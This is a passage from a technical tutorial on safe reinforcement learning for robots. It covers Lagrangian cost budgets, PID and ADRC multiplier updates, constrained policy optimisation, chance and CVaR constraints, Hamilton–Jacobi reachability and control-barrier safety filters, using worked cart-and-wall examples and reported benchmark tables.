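L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to minimize L. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can make L as negative as they like by raising λ. If the policy is under budget, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J(π). The policy that achieves the highest L against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest J(π) within the budget.

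A learning algorithm approximates this game by alternating between two steps. With λ fixed, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, so any existing algorithm can do it. The program then runs the new policy, estimates its cost, and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d)),

where α is a small step size. The multiplier acts as the price of one unit of cost, measured in points of reward. It rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls while the cost is below it.

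For the delivery robot, the fast route is worth 10 − 30λ and the slow route 6 − 10λ, which are equal at λ = 0.2. When λ is below 0.2, the robot takes the fast route and exceeds its budget, so λ rises. When λ is above 0.2, the robot takes the slow route and λ falls. At exactly 0.2, every mixture of the routes is worth 4 points, including always taking the fast one, because a fixed λ cannot represent a limit on cost. Continually adjusting λ keeps the average cost near 20.

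Adjusting the penalty weight on cost also saves the designer from having to guess it. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower zone. The robot ran up very high costs when the weight was fixed at 1, and never learned to earn any reward when it was fixed at 5.

### Why the price oscillates

A neural-network policy changes gradually as the price changes, and this delay causes trouble. Let g = J_C − d be the excess cost. In a simplified model, g falls at a rate proportional to how far the price is above its correct value λ\*:

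g′ = −k(λ − λ\*) and λ′ = αg,

where k is a positive constant. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives g″ = −kαg, which describes a weight on a spring without friction. The excess cost swings above and below zero for ever. The price keeps rising as long as the cost is over budget, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the budget. The policy then becomes too cautious until the price has come down again.

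Control engineers call this integral control, because the price is a running total of past errors. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, added the other two terms of a standard industrial controller, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

λ = max(0, K_P g + K_I ∫g dt + K_D g′).

In the spring model, the proportional term K_P g acts as friction, so the oscillations die out. The derivative term K_D g′ raises the Lagrange multiplier while the cost is rising, even if the cost is within budget.

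The correct penalty weight can also change during training. In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, a simulated ant trained with an adjustable penalty weight stayed roughly within its cost budget until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose faster than the weight could adjust.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats such changes as disturbances. It uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which keeps a running estimate of how everything other than the Lagrange multiplier is changing the cost, and adjusts the multiplier to cancel that effect. The method also tightens the budget gradually, starting from the policy's current cost, so the multiplier doesn't jump at the start of training. PID is a special case of its update rule.

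They compared the three rules on CarPush, in which a car pushes a box, and RacecarGoal, in which a racing car drives to a goal. The table shows the percentage of training during which the cost exceeded its limit, for three underlying learning algorithms.

| Algorithm | Task | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | CarPush | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| PPO | RacecarGoal | 81 | 72 | 47 |
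| TRPO | CarPush | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| TRPO | RacecarGoal | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| TD3 | CarPush | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| TD3 | RacecarGoal | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC had the lowest figure in every row, though it hardly helped with TD3 on RacecarGoal. Even in the best case, the policy was over its limit for 29% of training. Some violations also remain when training ends. On a swimming task, the final violation rate with PPO was 28% under PID and 14% under ADRC, and with TRPO it was 38% under PID and 12% under ADRC.

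The augmented Lagrangian is another way to damp the oscillation. It adds a penalty proportional to the square of the excess cost g, which changes the effective multiplier from λ to λ + ρg, where ρ is a constant. The added ρg is again a proportional term. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used this penalty to train diffusion policies, which produce an action by removing noise from random numbers in several steps. These policies met the cost limit on every task tested. The same penalty did not consistently improve a standard policy that draws its actions from a bell curve.

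### Constrained Policy Optimization

If a method adjusts the penalty on cost during training, only its final policy is supposed to meet the budget. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO; Achiam et al., 2017) was the first general method designed to keep the policy close to meeting the budget throughout training.

Before each update, the learner has data from its current policy, πₖ, but needs to know what a new policy would cost. CPO estimates this from the cost advantage A_C(x, u), which is the extra future cost of taking action u in state x instead of acting as πₖ usually does. It averages the advantages of the new policy's actions over the states that πₖ visits. The estimated cost of the new policy is then

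J_C(πₖ) + (average of A_C) / (1 − γ).

This estimate is inexact because the new policy will visit different states than πₖ does. The error is small if the two policies are similar, so CPO considers only policies in a trust region around πₖ, where the average KL divergence from πₖ (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) is at most δ. Among the policies in this region whose estimated cost is within the budget, CPO picks the one with the highest estimated reward.

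Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost of the new policy is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest size, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The bound is weak for typical discount factors. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the second term is about 140. If a step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound rules out nothing. For the same ε, bringing the second term down to 1 would require a δ of about 0.0000005, and training would hardly move. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that provably never exceeds the budget, but set it aside because its steps would be too small.

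The practical algorithm doesn't have even the weaker guarantee. Solving each update exactly takes too much computation for a large network, so CPO approximates the reward and cost by linear functions and the trust region by a quadratic one. It also estimates every quantity from a limited number of trials. The proof doesn't cover the errors these approximations and estimates introduce. If a bad update takes the policy so far over budget that no policy in the trust region meets the constraint, CPO ignores the reward for one step and only reduces the cost.

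*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) reports that CPO tends to oscillate around the budget and overshoot it. The paper attributes this to noisy cost estimates and to the constraint having no effect until the policy is close to the limit. Its method, C-TRPO, redefines the distance between policies so that it grows to infinity at the edge of the budget. A trust region of any size then contains only policies within the budget. With exact calculations, a policy that started within the budget would never leave it. In practice, C-TRPO must also estimate costs, so it keeps a recovery step.

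One study compared C-TRPO with nine earlier methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four navigation and four locomotion, training each method five times for 10 million steps. CPO was still over budget at the end of training. TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier finished within budget, but its total excess cost during training was notably higher than C-TRPO's. C-TRPO also finished within budget and earned about as much reward as the leading methods. P3O, a penalty method, had even less excess cost during training than C-TRPO but earned less reward.

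### Two policies with the same average cost

Suppose one policy has a cost of 10 in every episode, while another has a cost of 0 in 99 episodes out of 100 and 1,000 in the other. A robot following the first policy might brush against a shelf ten times per journey, while one following the second might occasionally run someone over. Both policies have an expected cost of 10, so both satisfy a budget of 10. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) criticizes expected cost for treating rare severe events and frequent mild ones as equal, and proposes also measuring the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps.

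The budget still gives some protection. If costs are never negative, an average of 10 means at most 1% of episodes can cost 1,000 or more, and the risky policy is the worst case the budget permits.

Learning makes the problem worse. If the program runs the risky policy and estimates its cost from batches of 20 episodes, 82% of the batches contain no accident. The measured cost in those batches is zero, so the program lowers the penalty weight on cost. A batch with one accident has an average cost of 50, so the program raises the weight sharply, but only after the harm has happened.

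Data from *Saute RL* (2022) show that a method can lower the average cost while making the worst episodes worse. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, an unconstrained learner had an average cost of 19.9 per episode during training, with a 99th percentile of 68. A learner with a PID multiplier had a lower average, 13.7, but a higher 99th percentile, 83. *Saute RL* instead requires each episode to stay within its budget with probability one. It adds the remaining budget to the robot's state, so the policy can act more cautiously as the budget runs down. This reduced the average cost to 0.2 and the 99th percentile to zero, while the reward was 2.81, compared with 2.96 for the unconstrained learner.

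### Putting a limit on the tail

A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost C exceeds a threshold ℓ. It requires P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε, where ε is a small probability. With ℓ = 100 and ε = 0.02, the risky policy still satisfies the constraint, because only 1% of its episodes exceed the threshold. It would do so even if the accident had a cost of a million, because the constraint does not depend on how far the cost exceeds ℓ.

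Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes, takes the size of the costs into account. With ε = 0.02, half of the risky policy's worst episodes cost 1,000 and half cost nothing, so its CVaR is 500. The steady policy's CVaR is 10, so a limit of 100 on CVaR rejects the risky policy and accepts the steady one. However, a batch of 100 episodes contains only two from the worst 2%, so the CVaR estimate is very noisy.

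Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, get round some of this noise by using every episode. Cantelli's inequality says that if C has mean μ and variance σ², and μ is below ℓ, then

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

Their method, Canary, requires the right-hand side to be at most ε. The risky policy has mean 10 and variance 9,900, so with ℓ = 100 the bound is 9,900/18,000, or 55%, and Canary would reject the policy. The true probability is 1%, so the bound can be very conservative, but no bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter.

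Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three simulated tasks with ε = 0.02. In EcoAnt, an ant runs forward on a limited battery. PointGoal is a rebuilt Safety-Gymnasium task, and in IcyLake the agent crosses a small grid with dangerous tiles. They compared Canary with PPO, which had no constraint, CPO, which used the chance constraint directly, and CVaR-CPO, which limited the CVaR. Each table cell gives the percentage of episodes over the cost limit, followed by the average reward, both measured over the second half of training in 30 runs.

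| Task | Cost limit | PPO | CPO | CVaR-CPO | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 150 | 69.4% / 1,321 | 3.0% / 203 | 3.8% / 123 | 0.2% / 81 |
| PointGoal | 100 | 51.2% / 69.0 | 6.0% / 12.1 | 1.5% / 6.4 | 1.1% / 4.0 |
| IcyLake | 5.5 | 30.8% / 1.00 | 4.1% / 0.96 | 2.0% / 0.93 | 1.6% / 0.67 |

Canary had the fewest violations on every task, but also the lowest reward. On EcoAnt, its violation rate was only a tenth of the allowed 2%, and its reward was less than half of CPO's. Someone who can accept a 2% risk is therefore giving up reward for safety they did not ask for. But assuming a more convenient cost distribution can be dangerous. If Tangri and Calliess had modelled EcoAnt's costs as a bell curve with the same mean and variance, they would have underestimated the violation rate by a factor of about two million.

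Canary's advantage in noise disappears when costs are rare. In the hard case, most batches of 20 episodes contain no cost at all, so the measured mean and variance are both zero and the risky policy looks perfect. A more frequent warning signal would help, such as a cost for driving fast near people. In their CPO experiments, Achiam and colleagues used a learned model to predict the probability of soon entering an unsafe state, and added that probability to each step's cost.

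### A constraint on every state

The strictest fix is to forbid failure at every step, which is how control theory defines safety. A budget of zero does this in principle, because a nonnegative cost can average zero only if failures have probability zero. But the cost can then never fall below the budget, so the penalty weight on cost can rise during training but never decrease, and the policy may become too cautious to complete its task.

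In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) require F(x), the discounted number of unsafe steps after the robot starts in state x, to stay below a limit for every x. Safe episodes from other starting states therefore cannot make up for a dangerous one. A second neural network computes a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state, which sets how heavily that state's constraint is weighted.

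Training such a network with the usual update makes the oscillation worse, because raising the multiplier in one state also changes it in neighbouring states. Zhang and colleagues add the squared penalty of the augmented Lagrangian and train the network to match a target multiplier for each state, max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)). The learned multiplier rises around an obstacle when the robot moves faster, because the robot, like the cart rolling towards a wall, needs more room to brake at higher speed.

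On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with robots ranging from a point to the ant, their method had the best overall combination of high reward and low cost. A PID version oscillated less than the plain multiplier but often got less reward. Two other methods, P3O and CRPO, had difficulty meeting the constraint even on the simpler driving tasks.

To avoid excessive caution, Zhang and colleagues allowed F(x) to be as high as 0.1 in these experiments, which does not rule out failure. With their discount factor of 0.99, a robot certain to have one unsafe step 230 steps from now is within this limit. Their proof that the method converges to the best safe policy assumes that reward is a concave function of the policy and F a convex one, which is not generally true of neural-network policies.

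To constrain every state, the designer must decide which events count as failures. If brushing a shelf counts, the constraint rules out both the steady policy and the risky one. If only hitting a person counts, the designer can forbid that at every step and use a budget to limit scrapes.

### Where a budget works well

A limit on the expected total suits costs that add up, such as a fleet's electricity bill or the wear on a motor, where it matters little which journey caused the most wear. EcoAnt's chance constraint is better suited to a single robot's energy use, because one journey that drains the battery may strand the robot.

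Budget methods also require little design work, because they need a cost signal but no equations for the robot or its surroundings. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, contrast them with methods from control theory, which can enforce a constraint at every time step but usually need an accurate model or functions that an expert has designed by hand. One such method, ATACOM, has fine-tuned policies on a real robot that plays air hockey. Magliano and colleagues point out that the guarantee from budget methods is only probabilistic and holds only once training has converged.

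Budget methods work with very large networks because they need no model of the system's dynamics. In 2017 Achiam and colleagues used CPO on a simulated humanoid whose state has 102 numbers. Researchers now apply the same idea to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) explains that SafeVLA treats the training of such a model as a constrained MDP with a budget for each safety cost. SafeVLA's designers also try to provoke unsafe behaviour so that the model can learn from it.

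*ShieldVLA* (2026) reports that training these models under a cost budget often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. Its method instead estimates which situations the robot can still get out of safely, pursues reward in those, and concentrates on recovery near unsafe states. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, this reduced the total safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the task success rate by 0.13.

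A robot that learns from a cost signal also has to incur costs before it can learn to avoid them. *SafeDojo* (2026) tries to reduce this harm by training a vision-language-action model on imagined movements generated by a learned world model. After training, nothing in a budget method checks the robot's next action. *VLSA* (2025) makes this criticism of SafeVLA, whose safety at run time depends entirely on the network's output.

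## Reachability: which states can still avoid failure or attain a goal

To check a robot's next action, a program has to determine whether the robot could still avoid failure after taking it. The robot's distance from failure is not enough to determine this, as the example of the cart rolling towards a wall showed.

Suppose the cart is a distance d from the wall, moves towards it at speed v, and can brake at a rate of at most a. Under full braking it stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a). If we count a cart that stops exactly at the wall as safe, it can avoid a crash only when

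d ≥ v²/(2a).

The cart's viable set consists of the states that satisfy this inequality and those in which the cart is moving away from the wall. At 2 m/s with a = 4 m/s², the cart needs 0.5 m to stop. If it is only 0.3 m from the wall, it has not failed yet but can no longer avoid failure. Even under full braking, it hits the wall 0.18 seconds later at about 1.3 m/s.

A policy that never brakes at more than 2 m/s² needs 1 m to stop from the same speed, so it crashes from some states in which a better policy would not. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call the states from which a given policy stays safe its feasible set. The viable set is the largest feasible set that any policy can achieve. They point out that using too small a set reduces performance. For example, a cart that always keeps 1 m of room has to slow down earlier than it needs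 to.

### The worst margin over time

For most robots, nobody can write down the viable set by hand. The usual way to compute it starts from a safety margin g(x), which is negative in the failure set and at least zero everywhere else. For the cart, g is the distance d. The safety value of a policy in state x is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it starts at x and follows that policy. V(x) is the highest safety value any policy can achieve from x, and x is viable exactly when V(x) ≥ 0.

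For a cart approaching the wall, V = d − v²/(2a), the distance left after full braking. At 0.3 m from the wall and 2 m/s, V is −0.2 m because the cart needs 0.5 m to stop.

V satisfies a recursion. The worst margin over a whole run is the smaller of the margin now and the worst margin over the rest of the run. No action can change the margin now, so the best action is the one that leads to the next state with the highest value:

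V(x) = min{g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))}.

This has the same form as the recursion for reward, but with a minimum instead of a sum, as in ACQL's safety critic. If a robot's margins at four successive steps are 5, 5, −1 and 5 metres, it crashes at the third step, but its margins sum to 14. A robot that always keeps a margin of 1 metre never crashes, but its margins sum to only 4. The minimums are −1 for the first robot and 1 for the second, so they rank the safe robot higher.

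### A disturbance as an opponent

Real robots also meet gusts, other vehicles and errors in their own models. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the subject of a tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, treats all of these as the moves of an opponent who wants the robot to fail. The opponent picks a disturbance w, within fixed limits, after seeing the robot's action:

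V(x) = min{g(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w))}.

If gusts can push the cart towards the wall at up to 1 m/s², only 3 m/s² of braking is guaranteed, and the cart needs 0.67 m to stop from 2 m/s instead of 0.5 m. The designer chooses the limit on w. If it is too low, the guarantee does not cover the gusts that actually occur. If it exceeds the cart's 4 m/s² of braking, gusts within the limit can push even a resting cart into the wall, and the viable set is empty.

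Some disturbances have no firm limit. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for a set in which some policy can keep the robot for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. In principle, we can find the largest such set by starting with all states outside the failure set and removing those from which every policy is too likely to leave the set. Removing states may make others unsafe, so we repeat this until the set stops shrinking.

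In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation. For safety up to a final time T, it is

min{∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w), g(x) − V} = 0,

with V = g at time T. Here f gives the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V lists how fast V changes along each coordinate of the state. The equation ensures that V never exceeds the present margin. Where V is lower than the margin, the worst moment is still to come, and V stays constant as long as both sides play their best moves. The braking cart illustrates this. Its distance d shrinks at the rate v, and so does its stopping distance v²/(2a), so the difference between them does not change. The gradient ∇V also identifies the safest action, which is the one that raises V fastest or lowers it least.

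Conventional solvers store V at the points of a grid. With 100 points per axis, the cart's two-number state needs 10,000 points. The quadrotor that can move sideways and tilt has a six-number state, which needs 10¹² points, or 4 terabytes at four bytes per point. The solver has to update every point at every time step. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* cites a four-dimensional computation that took three days, and puts the limit for exact computation at five dimensions.

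### A network in place of the grid

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs V. Training adjusts the network to bring the left-hand side of the equation closer to zero at randomly chosen states and times. It starts at the final time, where V is known to equal g, and works backwards. Because the equation contains derivatives of V, the network's derivatives have to be accurate too. Networks built from sine functions achieved this, while three more common types had errors about ten times as large.

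The main test of DeepReach was a pursuit between two vehicles with a three-dimensional relative state. Both move at 0.75 m/s, and the pursuer has one second to get within 0.25 m of the other. After about 16 hours of training, DeepReach misclassified 0.43% of the state space by volume. Training took 20 hours for a nine-dimensional problem and 25 for a ten-dimensional one, so the time rose far more slowly than it would on a grid.

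The nine-dimensional problem had one pursuer and two evaders. Engineers had usually solved such problems by analyzing each pair of vehicles separately and combining the results. DeepReach found positions that look safe in this pairwise analysis but from which the pursuer can force the two evaders to collide.

Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that the network will make errors, which makes it difficult to guarantee safety. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) adapts earlier convergence proofs for neural equation solvers to DeepReach. But such proofs describe the limit as training keeps improving, and every real training run stops with some error left. That error matters most near the edge of the viable set, where V is so close to zero that a small error changes its sign. Later methods correct the edge by a statistically chosen amount.

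### Learning the safety value from trials

DeepReach needs the robot's equations, but reinforcement learning can estimate values from trials alone, by repeatedly replacing each estimate with the right-hand side of the recursion. For discounted reward, this works because the update is a contraction. Each update multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of estimates by at most γ, so all sets converge to the same values.

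The safety recursion is not a contraction, and it can have false solutions. For example, if the margin g(x) is never below −100, then V = −100 everywhere satisfies the recursion, because the minimum of g(x) and −100 is −100. A learning algorithm that started with this estimate would never change it, and would continue to classify every state as unsafe.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, used a discounted version that removes this problem:

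V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))}.

The update describes a run that ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. Its first term pulls a false estimate back towards the real margins, and the update is now a contraction with a single solution. Q-learning that stores a separate value for every state and action can converge to that solution. Fisac and colleagues checked their results against exact and numerical solutions, then used neural networks on simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

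The discounted solution is too optimistic because a run that ends early may end before the crash. Suppose a robot has a margin of 1 metre for n steps and a margin of −1 metre from then on, whatever it does. Its discounted value is 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ at 0.99, this is positive for n ≥ 69, so at 50 commands a second the robot looks safe if its unavoidable crash is at least 1.4 seconds away. With γ at 0.9999, the crash must be more than two minutes away for the robot to look safe. Researchers therefore raise γ towards 1 during training, but this weakens the contraction that makes learning work.

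*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) compares discounted formulations that keep the correct set of states. A simple way is to multiply the margin t steps ahead by γᵗ before taking the minimum. Since γᵗ is positive, a failure keeps its negative sign however distant it is, but its size shrinks. With γ at 0.99, a failure of −1 metre 500 steps ahead gives a value of −0.007, while every viable state has a value of 0. A network would have to be accurate to a few millimetres to distinguish them.

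### Reaching a target without failing on the way

Most tasks also have a target to reach. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to reach-avoid sets. Let h(x) be a second margin, which is at least zero inside the target and negative outside it. With signs chosen so that positive values are good, their recursion is

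V(x) = min{g(x), max{h(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))}}.

The inner maximum takes the larger of two values, one for counting the present state as the arrival and one for continuing. The outer minimum makes the result negative if the robot fails before it arrives. V(x) ≥ 0 exactly when the robot can reach the target safely.

We cannot find this set by taking the viable states that can reach the target. A robot may be able to stay safe forever by waiting, and to reach its dock by driving through a person, but have no safe route to the dock. The set can also include states that are not viable, from which the robot reaches the target and then fails. If the target is a mark 0.2 m from the wall, a cart that is 0.3 m away and moving at 2 m/s reaches it just before crashing. To keep the robot safe after it arrives, the designer has to include only viable states in the target.

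Here discounting makes the set too small instead of too large, because a run that ends early counts as a success only if the robot is already in the target. Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted set lies inside the true reach-avoid set for every γ below 1 and, under mild conditions, approaches that set as γ approaches 1. They also prove that tabular Q-learning converges with probability one if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. Neither result carries over when a neural network replaces the table.

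In experiments, the network sometimes predicted success for states from which its policy then failed. The rate of these false successes was 6.6% for a simulated car with a three-number state, 7.9% for a car that turned less sharply, 20% for a lunar lander with a six-number state, and 23.3% for a game in which one car defends a target against another.

The method still had an advantage over training on ordinary reward. In one test, a particle that always drifts upwards had to steer around two thin obstacles. Policies trained on a sum of rewards and penalties hit the obstacles when the particle started below them, while the reach-avoid policy failed only near the edge of the region from which success was possible.

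Hsu and colleagues recommend treating the network as an "untrusted oracle". A program simulates the network's policy from the current state and checks whether the run succeeds, rather than relying on the network's prediction. If the simulator is exact, this reduces the false-success rate to zero, so some safety filters use such a check.

This check is much weaker when there is an opponent, because the simulation needs an opponent who plays well. In the two-car game, Hsu and colleagues took starting positions from which the learned attacker beat the learned defender, and tried 59,049 other sequences of steering commands for the defender. In 33% of these positions, at least one sequence stopped the attacker.

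### Earning reward inside the viable set

A policy that maximises V always takes the safest action, even when no danger is nearby. Yu and colleagues instead maximise reward while requiring the policy's own safety value to be at least zero in every viable starting state. To impose this constraint, they use a network that computes a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state.

The viable states are not known in advance. In nonviable states, no policy can meet the constraint, so the multiplier would grow without limit. Yu and colleagues cap it at a large number, which leaves reward with little influence in those states, and the policy minimizes the violation.

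They prove that training converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy, one that small changes cannot improve. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the value estimates update much faster than the policy, and the policy much faster than the multipliers. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a similar result with a fourth learning speed for a separate estimate of reachability. Neither result proves that a trained network is safe, because both guarantee only a local optimum for an idealised learner.

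In experiments on a problem like the cart's, with limits on both position and speed, the learned set closely matched the one from a grid solver. Yu and colleagues also trained a simulated quadrotor to follow a circle that passes outside its permitted heights of 0.5 to 1.5 metres. Over five training runs, their policies learned to stay within the limits while following the rest of the circle closely. A method with a hand-designed control barrier function was also safe, but it treated any vertical movement as dangerous, so the quadrotor only flew sideways.

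Yu and colleagues' method explores the edge of the viable set while it learns, which causes more violations early in training. They say it provides safety only after training has converged.

In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) avoid multipliers by capping the estimated future reward at the safety value of the current policy. The policy pursues reward while the estimate is below the cap, but where the estimate would exceed it, the policy can improve only by becoming safer. They prove convergence for finite problems, and their neural-network policies had almost no violations in simulated tests with adversarial disturbances. Because the cap compares reward points with a safety margin in metres, they have to rescale the margin to match the rewards. The "and" operator in signal temporal logic has the same problem.

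### Looking more than one step ahead

All these recursions compute a state's value from the estimated value of the next state. When a robot hits the floor, the first update lowers the value of the state just before impact, the next update lowers the value of the state before that, and so on. If a humanoid starts to fall 100 steps before it hits the floor, information about the impact has to pass through 100 estimates, each with its own error.

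*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps. It uses the network's estimate only for what comes after those steps, and sometimes leaves it out. With the paper's settings, the number of steps averages 100, and each update shrinks the difference between two estimates by about half, while the one-step method shrinks it by 1% at γ = 0.99.

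The researchers tested this on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, which they disturbed with pushes or thrown balls. The networks rated the safety of the robot's states under a fixed walking policy. For the states from which the robot later failed, the table gives the percentage that each network rated as safe. The last column is for a network trained directly on the outcomes of complete runs, which are hard to obtain outside controlled tests.

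| Test | One-step | Multi-step | Trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Simulation, rough ground | 59.7 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Simulation, thrown balls | 60.5 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Real robot, flat ground | 45.2 | 20.3 | 19.9 |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 72.2 | 30.5 | 23.2 |

In four of the five tests, the one-step network missed about half or more of the dangerous states, too many for a reliable safety check. The multi-step network missed almost none on flat ground in simulation, but it still missed a fifth to a third on the real robot. The network trained on outcomes did little better there, so a better recursion alone would not have prevented most of these misses. Chen and colleagues trained all the networks in simulation and suggest that the real robot's noisy sensors and less predictable movements made long-range predictions less accurate.

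### Enclosing everything a policy can do

The methods above work backwards from failure or a target to find what the best policy could achieve. Forward reachability takes a trained policy and a set of starting states, and computes every state the closed-loop system could enter under any permitted disturbance. The states it could enter over a period of time form the forward reachable tube. If the tube contains no failure states, the policy is safe for that period.

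Exact tubes are usually too complicated to compute, so programs enclose them in simpler shapes such as boxes. If a box misses the failure set, the policy is safe at that step, but a box that touches the failure set doesn't prove the policy unsafe, because the system may never enter that part of the box. If the box at some later step fits inside the starting set, and no box up to then has touched the failure set, the policy is safe forever.

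Errors build up because each step encloses the whole previous box, including the parts that the robot cannot reach. Suppose the state is a single number x between −1 and 1, the policy is u = −x, and the next state is x + 0.1u. The true next state is 0.9x, so after 50 steps x lies within about 0.005 of zero. A crude program might record only that x and u both lie between −1 and 1, and not that they always have opposite signs. It would then compute that the next state lies between −1.1 and 1.1, and after 50 steps its range would be ±117.

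Errors also build up without a policy. In suitable units, the position and velocity of a weight on a frictionless spring move around a circle. If the starting set is an upright square, it rotates by 45 degrees in an eighth of a cycle, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. If each box is used as the starting set for the next eighth of a cycle, the box is 16 times as wide after a full cycle, although the true set is back where it started.

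Shapes that can turn with the motion avoid this error. Zonotopes, which are sums of line segments, are a common choice. But for nonlinear robots, many of these methods replace the dynamics with a linear approximation and enlarge the set to cover the difference. Bansal and Tomlin note that the result can be far too cautious, especially with disturbances.

Reachable sets grow partly because the possible positions really do spread out over time. If a car on a motorway can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s², its possible positions cover 8 metres of road after one second and 72 metres after three. A robot that had to avoid every position the car could reach in the next minute could hardly move in traffic.

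Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, gives two further reasons why verifying a driving policy in advance is often infeasible. The proof would have to cover every possible traffic situation, and every change to the policy would require a new proof. Krasowski instead computes safe actions while the vehicle drives, starting from its current state at every time step. The starting set is then small, and if the vehicle always keeps a safe way to stop, the tube has to cover only the few seconds needed to stop.

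## Safety filters: correcting the policy's actions as it runs

Krasowski's method is a safety filter, a program that sits between the policy and the motors. At every step, the policy proposes an action and the filter checks whether the robot could still avoid failure after taking it. If so, the filter passes the action on unchanged. Otherwise, it sends the motors a different action that keeps the robot safe.

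Suppose the cart is 0.55 m from the wall, is moving towards it at 2 m/s, can brake or accelerate at up to 4 m/s², and receives 50 commands a second. If the policy proposes full acceleration, the cart will be 0.51 m from the wall one step later and will need 0.54 m to stop, so the filter brakes instead. If the policy proposes coasting, the cart will have 0.51 m left and need 0.50 m to stop, so the filter allows it, but it would block coasting at the next step.

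This filter keeps the cart off the wall whatever the policy does, including early in training, when the policy's actions are mostly random. As with Perkins and Barto's switching controllers, the proof holds however the learner chooses actions, provided that the cart starts in the viable set and can brake as hard as the filter assumes. Filters for more complicated robots differ mainly in what they use instead of an exact viable set.

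### Control barrier functions

The filter above does nothing until the last possible step and then brakes with full force. A control barrier function h leads to earlier and gentler corrections. It is non-negative on a safe region, and the filter limits how fast it may fall:

h′ ≥ −κh,

where κ is a positive constant, the gain. Far from the edge of the region, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all. The inequality implies that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−κt), so a robot that starts inside the region stays there.

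For the cart, let h be the safety value d − v²/(2a). If u is the commanded braking, between −a and a, then d′ = −v and v′ = −u, so

h′ = −v + vu/a.

Substituting this into the inequality and solving for u gives, for a cart moving towards the wall,

u ≥ a(1 − κh/v).

At d = 0.6 m, v = 2 m/s and a = 4 m/s², h is 0.1 m. With a gain of 5 per second, the cart must brake at a rate of at least 4 × (1 − 0.25) = 3 m/s². If the policy proposes 1 m/s², the filter raises it to 3, but if the policy proposes 3.5, the filter leaves it unchanged. At the same speed, the cart may coast at 0.9 m from the wall and must brake fully at 0.5 m. As long as h ≥ 0, the required braking never exceeds a, so the cart can always brake hard enough.

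The gain determines how early the filter acts. With a gain of 1 per second, a cart moving at 2 m/s may coast only if it is at least 2.5 m from the wall. As the gain rises, the filter behaves more like the one that acts only at the last moment.

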